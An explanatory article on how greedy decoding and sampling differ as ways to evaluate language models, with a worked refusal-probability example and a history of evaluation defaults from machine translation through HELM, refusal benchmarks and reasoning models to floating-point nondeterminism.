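# Greedy decoding and the claims it produced about language models

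## How probabilities become an answer, and what one answer measures

Greedy decoding is a rule for generating text from a language model. Given some text, the model computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Greedy decoding appends the most probable piece and repeats the process until the answer ends. The rule takes little compute and needs no random numbers. For years, many researchers used it to test language models and reported the single answer it gave as the model's behavior.

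People who use these models mostly get answers drawn at random according to the probabilities instead. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, criticise this mismatch between how researchers test models and how companies run them. Researchers have rerun tests of truthfulness, social bias, memorised text, refusal and reasoning with random draws, and some published conclusions changed while others held. Sorting these cases takes a little arithmetic, which is easiest to follow on a model small enough to write out in full.

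### Next-token probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual size of that vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. For every token $v$ the model computes a score $z_v$, the token's logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

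$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The probabilities of the possible next tokens are all positive and add up to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The probabilities of all the texts that could answer a prompt form the output distribution.

The model supplies the whole set of probabilities for the next token, and a separate procedure, called the decoding rule, chooses a token from it. Aboulalaâ objects to the common phrase "predict the next best word" for this reason.

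Now take a model that has just received a request it might refuse. Its first token can be A, B or C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Three continuations can follow A, two can follow B, and one follows C. (A real softmax never gives exactly zero, so think of all other tokens as negligible.) That makes six possible answers:

| Answer | First token | Second token | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
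| A1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| A3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| B1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| B2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| C1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Suppose that A1 is a refusal and the other five answers comply with the request.

### The decoding rules

Greedy decoding chooses $y_t = \arg\max_v \pi(v \mid y_{<t})$ at each step $t$, where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens so far. Here it chooses A, because 0.5 is greater than 0.4, and then the continuation with probability 0.4, which gives A1, the refusal. A test that records only this answer will show a refusal, even though the model complies 80% of the time.

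A1 has probability 0.20, and B1 has 0.36. Greedy decoding drops B at the first step, before computing the 0.9 probability of the token that follows it. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) state in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* that each greedy choice is only locally optimal, so the result is not guaranteed to be the most probable text.

Beam search keeps the $k$ most probable partial texts at each step, extends each of them by every possible token, and again keeps the best $k$. With $k = 2$ it keeps both A and B, compares their five extensions and returns B1. With $k = 1$ it is greedy decoding. A wider beam makes it easier to find a very probable text but doesn't guarantee finding one. Like greedy decoding, beam search involves no chance.

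Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs can differ. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line one unit long, divided into pieces whose lengths are the token probabilities. The piece for A is the longest, but half of all darts still miss it. If the probabilities are left unchanged, sampling token by token produces each complete text with exactly the probability the model gives it. A thousand runs of the example would contain about 200 refusals.

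Most systems adjust the probabilities before they draw. The temperature $T$ divides every logit, which is the same as raising every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$\pi_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}} = \frac{\pi(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u \pi(u)^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 0.5$ the power is 2, so the first-token probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.42, gives about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and at $T = 2$ they become about 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature zero", though real systems do not always return identical text at that setting.

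Temperature never removes a token altogether, and the probabilities of very unlikely tokens add up. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A sampled text of 500 tokens is then almost certain to include at least one of them, and everything after it has to continue from the mistake. Two other rules exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one and draws from those tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, also called "top-p", which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold $p$.

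In the example, top-k sampling with $k = 2$ discards a reasonable continuation of A, at 0.25, and keeps the unlikely continuation of B, at 0.1. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.85 keeps two first tokens, then all three continuations after A but only one after B. Holtzman and colleagues designed nucleus sampling to keep more candidates where the probabilities are flat and fewer where they are peaked.

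Running all of these rules on the same six answers gives the following.

| Decoding rule | Chance of A1 (refusal) | Chance of B1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 20% | 36% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.85 | 22% | 44% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 2 | 30% | 40% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 28% | 38% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.2 | 47% | 25% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.1 | 71% | 10% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
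| Beam search, k = 2 | 0% | 100% |

The model is the same in every row, so the refusal rate depends on both the model and the decoding rule, and a rate quoted without its rule is incomplete. The share of B1, the most probable answer, rises slightly as the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5, then drops sharply as the temperature falls further. This happens because temperature acts on one token at a time, and lowering it pushes the output towards the greedy answer.

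Some current products discourage or prevent users from changing the sampling settings. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results on hard mathematical and reasoning tasks. An error message that a developer quotes in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, gives 1 as the only temperature the model accepts. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, the temperature, top-p and top-k settings no longer have any effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Users can't request greedy decoding through an interface where these settings have no effect.

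### The greedy answer and the most probable answer

The single most probable complete text is the mode of the output distribution. In the example, the mode is B1, and greedy decoding misses it. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show the same thing in a real model. They gave Pythia 12B, an open-weights model, the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and checked whether it would produce the next 50. The greedy text matched the passage for 36 tokens. At the 37th, the passage's token ranked second, so greedy decoding took the first-ranked token instead and the text diverged from the passage. Had it taken the second-ranked token, every remaining token in the passage would have ranked first. The true passage was more probable overall than the greedy text, and top-k sampling with $k = 40$ produced it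 with probability 16.2%.

The mode, or most probable answer, can be very odd, so searching harder for it and reporting it may not help evaluators. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used an exact search to find the modes of LLaMA-7B, a base model (one trained only to predict text, before any training to follow instructions or refuse). For 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, the mode was no text at all.

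Suppose that the model gives the end-of-text marker a probability of 1% as the first token. A good answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. The empty answer is far more probable and may well be the mode, although sampling would return it only about once in a hundred tries. Greedy decoding would not return it, because another first token is more probable. Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model would have this problem. In their calculation, a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good possible abstracts, and a small share of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. Even if that share is one in a trillion, a bad text is still the mode, because the remaining probability is spread over so many good abstracts.

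The mode can also make a model look better than it is. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model that writes 100-word stories and has a one-in-ten chance of misspelling each word. A sampled story contains ten misspellings on average. The most probable story contains none, because the correct spelling of each word is more likely than an error, so anyone who read only that story would conclude that the model never misspells.

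A related problem is that different strings with the same meaning, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for the same probability, as Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition*. A meaning with many wordings can be by far the most likely even if each wording is improbable. In the worked example, compliance has five wordings and refusal has one. If the refusal is moved from A1 to B1, beam search correctly finds the mode and returns a refusal, even though the model complies 64% of the time. A better search would not have helped, because the claim is about a kind of text and the search looks only for the single most likely text.

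### One answer, a rate, and a chance over many tries

A statement such as "this model refuses this request" can concern any of these:

- the greedy answer, which either is a refusal or is not;
- the behaviour rate $p$, the probability that one sampled answer is a refusal;
- the chance of at least one refusal in $n$ sampled answers, which is $1-(1-p)^n$.

For the example at temperature 1 they come to "yes", 0.20 and, with ten answers, 89%.

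The behaviour rate has several names. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability of a query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call it query risk when the behaviour is a harmful answer, and write it as $\mathbb{P}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}[h(x;c)=1]$. Here $c$ is the prompt, $x$ is a sampled answer, and $h$ is a judge that marks each answer 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. Because the judge is part of the definition, a stricter one gives a different rate for the same model.

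Hayes and colleagues derive the formula for repeated sampling in two steps. One draw fails to show the behaviour with probability $1-p$. Independent draws multiply, so $n$ draws all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, and what remains is the chance of at least one success. With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$ that chance is 63%. Turned round, the formula gives the number of draws needed to reach a chosen probability $P$ of seeing the behaviour:

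$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

A tester needs 299 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with a rate of 1%. For the Pythia passage, which has a rate of 16.2%, the tester needs only 17.

Even a very low rate of harmful answers matters when a model has many users. Angell and colleagues describe a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful answer. It produces one harmful answer a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is again about 63%. This is why Jones and colleagues worry that a model can look safe in a small trial and still produce dangerous answers after release, even if the model hasn't changed.

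These quantities are easy to confuse when reading results. Angell and colleagues gave five models trained to refuse harmful requests 313 such requests, with no special phrasing to get round that training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the greedy answer was harmful on 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. This higher figure counts requests with any harmful answer, so it is not the rate at which the model gives harmful answers. A request that gets a harmful answer one time in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted, though a person who asked it once would almost certainly get a safe reply. A request with only safe answers would have the same chance of being counted if the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, so the figure also depends on a very accurate judge. Still, the experiment shows that a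 harmless greedy answer is weak evidence that the rate of harmful answers is negligible.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using an average rate over several prompts can give wrong results. Take 100 prompts with an average rate of 1%. If every prompt has a rate of 1%, a tester who draws 100 answers to each will see the behaviour on about 63 prompts. If one prompt has a rate of 100% and the rest have zero, the tester will see it on only that prompt, however many answers they draw.

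Real tests fall somewhere in between. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems with automatic checks. One sampled program per problem solved 28.8% of them, and 100 programs per problem solved 70.2%. If every problem had had a 28.8% success rate, 100 tries would have solved practically all of them, but the rates varied widely. For three problems shown in the paper, a single program passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. For the hardest, the formula gives only about a 39% chance of success in 100 tries. The best temperature also depended on the number of tries. For a smaller version of the model, it was 0.2 with one try and 0.8 with 100, since more varied attempts help when a single success is enough.

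Nobody knows $p$ exactly in most cases, and estimating it brings its own errors. Chen and colleagues warn against estimating $p$ from a few samples and putting the estimate into $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose that the true rate is 0.5, so that the chance of a success in two tries is 0.75. A tester who draws two samples will see no success, one or two, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the formula then yields 0, 0.75 or 1. The average of these is 0.625, which is too low. Their remedy is to draw $n$ samples, with $n$ at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

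$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

This is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain at least one correct one, and on average it is right.

Even when a behaviour appears in none of $n$ sampled answers, the sample puts an upper bound on its rate. Scholten and colleagues use a standard statistical bound, under which the rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ with 95% confidence. The bound is about 3% for a hundred answers but 95% for a single answer, which rules out very little. A greedy answer gives no such bound because it is not a random draw.

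If the behaviour is producing one particular text, such as the Pythia passage, the tester can calculate its rate without sampling by multiplying the model's probabilities for the text's tokens. For rare behaviours that many texts could show, Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful answers more readily. To correct for the alteration, they weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

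### How greedy scoring exaggerates

Averaging over the many questions in a benchmark does not necessarily cancel the errors in what greedy answers measure. Suppose a test has 100 questions, a model answers each one correctly with probability 0.6, and the greedy answer to each is correct. Greedy decoding scores 100, while sampling one answer per question scores about 60, give or take five. If the probability is instead 0.4 on every question and the greedy answers are all wrong, greedy decoding scores 0 and sampling scores about 40.

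Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a small difference between two models or hide a large one. Two models with rates of 0.55 and 0.45 on every question could score 100 and 0, while two with rates of 0.55 and 0.95 could both score 100.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out the effect of greedy decoding on true-or-false questions that a model answers with a single token. The greedy answer is correct exactly when the correct token has a probability above one half, so greedy scoring rounds each question's probability of a correct answer to 0 or 1. If these probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, their average is 2/3, but the greedy score is 3/4 because three quarters of them are above one half. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding leaves the average at one half but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Sampling each question repeatedly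 could bring the uncertainty of the score down towards the level set by the 1/12 variance, but repeating questions under greedy decoding does not reduce it.

Miller advises leaving the temperature unchanged unless the aim is to study the model at a different temperature. If the answer is one token, the tester can use the probability of the correct token as the score. For longer answers, the tester can sample several answers to each question and average their scores.

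With longer answers, the rounding has no threshold at one half. In the worked example, a compliance rate of 0.8 becomes a greedy score of 0. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) found something similar with real models. They tested four models on programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, and plotted the probability of success against temperature.

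At temperature zero that probability can only be 0 or 1, because the model gives the same answer every time. Almost all the curves took one of two shapes. Some started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose, and others started at 0, climbed to a peak and then fell. A sizeable group of easy questions had curves that started at 0 and peaked at a temperature very close to zero. The model got these questions right most of the time with a little randomness but wrong without it, so a greedy test would count them as questions the model cannot answer.

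Greedy and sampled averages need not differ much in practice. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gave three models 240 short arithmetic problems, once with greedy decoding and four times at each of several temperatures. Of the two models trained to follow instructions, Mixtral-8x7B scored 30.4% with greedy decoding and 30.3% at temperature 1, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 11.7% and 12.1%. OLMoE-7B, a base model, fell from 5.8% to 3.8%. Three models and one kind of task are limited evidence for a general claim. The averages can agree because nearly every question has a rate close to 0 or 1, so rounding changes little. They can also agree when the rates are spread out, as in Miller's evenly spread case, because questions rounded up can offset questions rounded down, even though the results on individual questions differ.

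## How deterministic decoding became standard in evaluation

Researchers were reporting a single deterministic answer well before large language models existed. The practice comes from machine translation, where it made sense because a system has to give its user one sentence. Searching for a very probable sentence was the obvious way to get the best one from the model. The system's builders had little reason to ask how often it would translate a sentence correctly over a hundred runs.

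### From translation to GPT-3

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used beam search in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, which described an early neural system for translating English into French. They reported that a beam of one, which is greedy decoding, already worked well, and that a beam of two gave most of the benefit of a wider search. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and used a beam of four with a length penalty of 0.6 to correct for plain beam search's tendency to favour short texts. Google's T5 model of 2019, which treats every language task as turning one text into another, used greedy decoding for most tasks, and a beam of four with the same length penalty for translation and summaries.

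GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was an early test of whether a model trained only to predict text could translate, answer questions and summarize without further training. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues chose a decoding rule for each task. They used greedy decoding for translation and for questions about a passage. For summaries they used top-k sampling with $k = 2$, because the results were less repetitive and copied less from the article than with greedy decoding.

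The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), hardly used greedy decoding. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, without having it generate text. For free-form answers, they used beam search with a beam width of four and a length penalty of 0.6. To study how the model associates words with gender, they sampled 800 continuations per prompt at temperature 1 with a nucleus threshold of 0.9.

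*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) notes that many works trace their methods for testing models by prompt back to this paper. But later evaluators mostly replaced beam search with greedy decoding. One probable reason, though this is a guess from the timing, is that OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an interface that had a temperature setting but no beam search, so outside researchers who wanted a deterministic answer set the temperature to zero.

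The other change concerns multiple-choice tests, which Biderman and colleagues call the most common approach in the literature. The standard method takes the option $a_i$ with the highest $\log P(a_i \mid x)$, where $x$ is the question. Many companies' interfaces don't reveal these probabilities, so evaluators using those interfaces have to let the model write its answer. If the answer is the letter of an option, greedy decoding (temperature zero) returns the most probable letter, just as comparing the letters' probabilities would, provided the model writes a letter at all. This made greedy decoding the natural substitute for the standard method.

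### HELM and the software defaults

By 2022 developers were testing their models on such different tasks that their results were hard to compare. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions. Before HELM, published results covered an average of 17.9% of its 16 core tests per model, and afterwards 96.0%. For most tests, Liang and colleagues generated one output per input, taking the most probable token at each step.

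HELM used temperature 0 and allowed at most five tokens on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but it made exceptions to temperature 0 for other tasks. It used temperature 0.3 and 128 tokens for summaries of news articles. For competition programming problems it used 0.2, because Chen and colleagues had suggested that value for a single attempt in their work on Codex. HELM also measured how varied the outputs were in a test of writing disinformation, which required more than one greedy answer.

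Liang and colleagues also ran every experiment three times, changing only the worked examples that come before the question in the prompt. The spread over the three runs shows how much the score depends on those examples. It does not measure how much the answers to one fixed prompt would vary under sampling.

HELM is a single project, but the defaults in shared evaluation software reach thousands of papers. The research group EleutherAI develops lm-evaluation-harness, a program that runs standard tests on almost any model. If a test's author leaves the generation settings empty, "greedy defaults are applied", according to the program's *TaskConfig* page. The default number of repeats is one. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the program, write that citing one of its tests with a version number has become a de facto reporting standard. A paper can therefore report results from greedy decoding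 even if nobody working on it considered how to decode.

They say they choose defaults by first following whatever the people who train models agree on. If there is no agreement, they use a benchmark's official code, then any consensus among evaluators, and finally their own preference among the common versions. They put trainers first partly because trainers often know best how to test new models, but also because trainers are hard to persuade and many users will copy them anyway. Most of this is meant to get everyone to use the same settings. That consistency is useful, but it is weak evidence that the settings measure what people want to know.

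Greedy decoding is also the default in more general software. Many researchers run open-weights models with Hugging Face's Transformers library. Its documentation says that greedy search is the default and works well for many tasks with short outputs, but that longer outputs can become highly repetitive. In OLMo-core, a library from the Allen Institute for AI, random sampling is on by default, but the default temperature is 0.0, so decoding is still greedy.

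In the Transformers library, a model can come with its own generation settings, which override the library's defaults. The same line of code may therefore decode one model greedily and sample from another, so readers can't tell which method was used when a paper reports "default settings".

Presets can also contain contradictory settings. NVIDIA packages a test from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, with temperature 0, a nucleus threshold of 0.00001 and ten samples per problem. Either of the first two settings leaves only one candidate token at each step, so the ten samples should be identical apart from small numerical differences between runs.

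Tests of refusal adopted deterministic decoding too. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) both measure how often specially written prompts get a model to comply with harmful requests. HarmBench uses greedy decoding and allows 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench uses temperature 0 and allows 150. Mazeika and colleagues had a good reason to fix such details, because they found that answer length alone could change an attack's measured success rate considerably, so papers that used different lengths were not comparable. The resulting "attack success rate" is the share of requests whose greedy answer is harmful. This may be quite different from the behaviour rate, which is the probability that an attack works on a given try, though the two are easily confused.

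### Fields that sampled from the start

Greedy decoding was never the norm in some fields, such as research on toxic text. The standard test there has been *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which gave models the beginnings of sentences from the web and sampled 25 continuations of each with a nucleus threshold of 0.9. It reported the toxicity of the worst continuation of each prompt, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

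That share counts a prompt if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, so a prompt with only a 5% rate of toxic continuations has about a 72% chance of being counted. Gehman and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could produce toxic text from an innocent beginning, and greedy decoding would have missed nearly all cases like this. But the share can overstate how often a model produces toxic text by as much as a greedy score can understate it, so sampling alone does not make a result easy to interpret.

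Researchers working on code also adopted sampling early. A programmer can run several candidate programs and keep one that passes the tests, so Chen and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of up to 100 attempts would succeed. Researchers working on mathematics used both greedy decoding and sampling. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues used temperature 0 when the model had one attempt at a problem and 0.7 when they drew 100 solutions for a second model to choose from.

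Researchers who study stories and other open-ended writing had a different reason to sample, since greedy text is often dull and repetitive. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) compares models at a temperature of 0.6 and tests how much this choice matters by varying the temperature on a story-writing task. Higher temperatures gave a more varied vocabulary with only a small loss of relevance, and had no consistent effect on the variety of meanings. Most models kept the same rank. This is a reasonable argument for using a single temperature to rank models by diversity on this task, though the diversity scores themselves did change.

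MT-Bench, from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), is harder to classify because its code sets the temperature by category. It has 80 questions in eight categories, and another model grades the answers. Writing and role-play questions get a temperature of 0.7, science and humanities get 0.1, and mathematics, reasoning, coding and information extraction get 0. People sometimes cite MT-Bench as a benchmark that uses temperature 0.7, but this is true for only a quarter of the questions. Even for those, the model gives one answer per question, which is enough for a noisy category average but provides little information about its performance on any single question.

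NVIDIA's *Custom Task Evaluation* guide divides tasks similarly in its example settings, which use a temperature of 0 for academic benchmarks, 0.2 for code and 0.7 for creative tasks. Greedy decoding dominated where a question had one right answer or the evaluator wanted a yes or a no, which covers knowledge tests, classification, translation and most refusal benchmarks. Researchers sampled when they cared about variety or about what a model might produce over many attempts. This division doesn't suit refusal, which belongs in both groups because each answer is either a refusal or not, but the users of a popular model make many attempts.

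### The reasons authors gave

The most common reason for using deterministic decoding is reproducibility. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Configuration Parameters* page has the note "Use 0 for reproducible results" beside the temperature setting. This reason is practical and fair, since an evaluator who reruns a test wants to get the same number. But there are other ways to get most of the benefit. Researchers who run a model themselves can fix the random numbers, and anyone can publish the outputs. Liang and colleagues released every prompt and completion from HELM, so other people can check the scoring without running a model.

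A second reason is fair comparison. Liang and colleagues argue that they are evaluating language models, not systems tuned to one task, so everything around the model should be the same for each. This supports using a single decoding rule, but not any particular one. Sampling every model at temperature 1 would be just as uniform. A uniform rule may also suit some models better than others. Liang and colleagues concede this about their prompts and other conditions, and recommend that developers state how their models should be evaluated.

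Cost is a good reason to collect a single answer per question, but it gives no reason to prefer the greedy one. HELM took 4,939 runs and 17.4 million queries, which cost $38,001 for commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours for open ones. Drawing 25 answers to each question, as Gehman and colleagues did, would have been far more expensive. But according to lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, greedy decoding and sampling both need one pass through the model per token, so one sampled answer takes as much computing as one greedy answer of the same length.

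Some writers also claim that greedy answers are better. The Columbia notes recommend greedy decoding as a first thing to try because it avoids improbable text. *Glitter or Gold?* (2023), which uses a language model to extract structured information from companies' sustainability reports, chose it to make outputs deterministic and to make the model follow instructions as closely as possible. The second reason is a claim about quality, and it may well be true for that task. However, the appendix that gives these reasons also sets a beam of six, which would make the procedure beam search.

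Greedy decoding also suits tests of a tool that always decodes greedily, because the greedy answer is the one its users will get. This reasoning fails when an evaluator wants to describe a model that other people will sample from. If the greedy answer is better than the sampled ones, testing only the greedy answer makes the model look more reliable than its users will find it.

Few authors tested whether greedy decoding affected their results before choosing it. *EVALOOOP* (2025) is an exception. It has a model write a program, describe it in words, and write a new program from the description, repeating this for up to ten rounds. The score is the number of rounds the program keeps working. Across 13 models and five runs, programs lasted an average of 6.38 rounds with greedy decoding and 6.37 with sampling. The researchers kept greedy decoding because its results were easier to reproduce.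 That choice seems well justified for a claim about the average, though not for one about individual tasks.

### Models that refuse temperature zero

All of this assumed that evaluators could choose the temperature, and reasoning models have weakened that assumption. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that greedy decoding made such long outputs more repetitive and made scores vary a lot between versions of the model. DeepSeek instead sampled 4 to 64 answers per question at temperature 0.6 and reported the average share of correct ones.

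Providers then began to take away the choice of decoding method, through the restrictions on Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 described in the previous section. HELM had recommended that developers say how their models should be tested, and in a way these developers have done so by favoring sampling.

In *M-GATE*, published in August, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested 53 models in 82 configurations on 30 languages. In one task, the model judges whether a sentence contains a grammatical error. In the other, it translates an English sentence into another language and back, and three other models score how much of the meaning was preserved. They ran the grammar task once at temperature 0 and three times at each model's default temperature, but ran translation only at temperature 0. Three runs at the default temperature would have roughly quadrupled the cost of translation,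 their most expensive task, and they consider faithful, deterministic output more appropriate for translation than variety. The second reason is a claim about validity that translation researchers also relied on a decade earlier.

Some of the reasoning models did not support temperature 0. Burkert and colleagues omitted the setting for these models, which then ran at their default temperature, and listed the results in the temperature-0 column with an asterisk, as "temp=0.00*". A reader who compares two models in that column may be comparing a greedy answer with a sampled one.

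To see how much this might matter, they tested five models at both settings on the same 600 items per task, in six languages. The table shows the change in score from temperature 0 to the default temperature, in points out of 100.

| Model | Grammar | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −3.4 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
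| Qwen 3.6 Max | +1.9 | −4.0 |

Burkert and colleagues counted the two settings as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the change lay within five points either way. Four of the five models passed on each task, with DeepSeek failing on grammar and Qwen on translation. This is decent evidence that most averages would change little with temperature, but weaker evidence that rankings would hold. On the benchmark's main grammar measure, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, Qwen scored 0.068 higher at its default temperature, which is more than the 0.05 gap below which the researchers advise against ranking models. No test of this kind can include configurations that don't accept temperature 0, which are the ones the asterisk refers to.

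Greedy decoding also influenced which questions went into M-GATE. Linguists wrote sentences meant to fool language models, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of five models misjudged it at temperature 0. Burkert and colleagues used that setting so that a sentence's selection would not depend on one noisy draw. The five models' greedy answers are therefore wrong unusually often on these questions. Some of the wrong answers may be only slightly more probable than the correct ones, in which case sampling would produce some correct answers. The grammar score of Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five, rose at the default temperature, but the change is small enough to be chance.

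Researchers can still choose how to decode open-weights models, and many continue to use greedy decoding. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 models on 1,485 problems with sampling switched off "to ensure deterministic outputs". The main finding is that small models beat large ones by an average of 28.4 percentage points on 115 of the problems, apparently because the large models write too much.

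The decoding rule matters more here than it does for an average over a whole benchmark, because Hakim picked the 115 problems by comparing greedy answers. Greedy decoding can exaggerate a small difference between two models' success rates on a problem. Averaging over many models reduces this effect, and the large models improved by 26.3 points when Hakim asked for brief answers, which suggests that wordiness does hurt them. But some of the 115 problems may have been selected because of the particular answers greedy decoding happened to produce, and repeating the greedy run would not show which ones.

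## Does temperature zero make a finding repeatable?

Researchers who test models at temperature zero usually say they do it for reproducibility, but a result can be repeatable in three senses. A second run may give the same text, or different text with the same score. Or the finding may hold for the output distribution, so that it describes the answers people get when they sample. In the six-answer example, greedy decoding returns the refusal A1 every time, so the text and the score repeat, but the model complies with the request 80% of the time when sampled.

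In practice, even the text often changes between runs. Anthropic's documentation warns that at temperature 0 "results will not be fully deterministic" (quoted in Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026, *GYROval*). The greedy rule involves no chance, but the logits it compares can differ slightly from run to run.

### From a rounding error to a different text

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1230, 4 and 4 from left to right, it rounds 1234 to 1230 after each addition and ends with 1230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1238 to 1240. BF16, a 16-bit format in which many language models run, keeps only two to three significant digits.

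Adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same total, so something must change the order between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the cause is mostly not the one commonly given, which is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable order. The lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

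According to the post, the order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial totals. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits on a busy server than on a quiet one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that servers also regroup requests while they generate tokens, so the order can change partway through an answer.

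These errors rarely matter unless two tokens nearly tie. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two greedy runs that split at such a point. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first gap, nearly six percentage points, corresponds to a difference of only 0.125 between the two logits. BF16 has no number between 20 and 20.125, so a single rounding step could close the gap for logits of about that size.

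Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, gave TinyLlama, a small open-weights model, 100 arithmetic problems in BF16 and again in FP16, a slightly finer 16-bit format, on the same hardware. The greedy answers differed on 59 problems. In 30 of these, the top two tokens had tied exactly in BF16. Once one token changed, the rest of the answer usually changed too, because the model computed every later probability from a different text. In one case, the two answers differed in length by 236 tokens.

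Longer answers are more likely to change between runs because they contain more tokens where a near-tie could go the other way. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a 10-token answer would change about 1% of the time and a 5,000-token chain of reasoning about 99% of the time.

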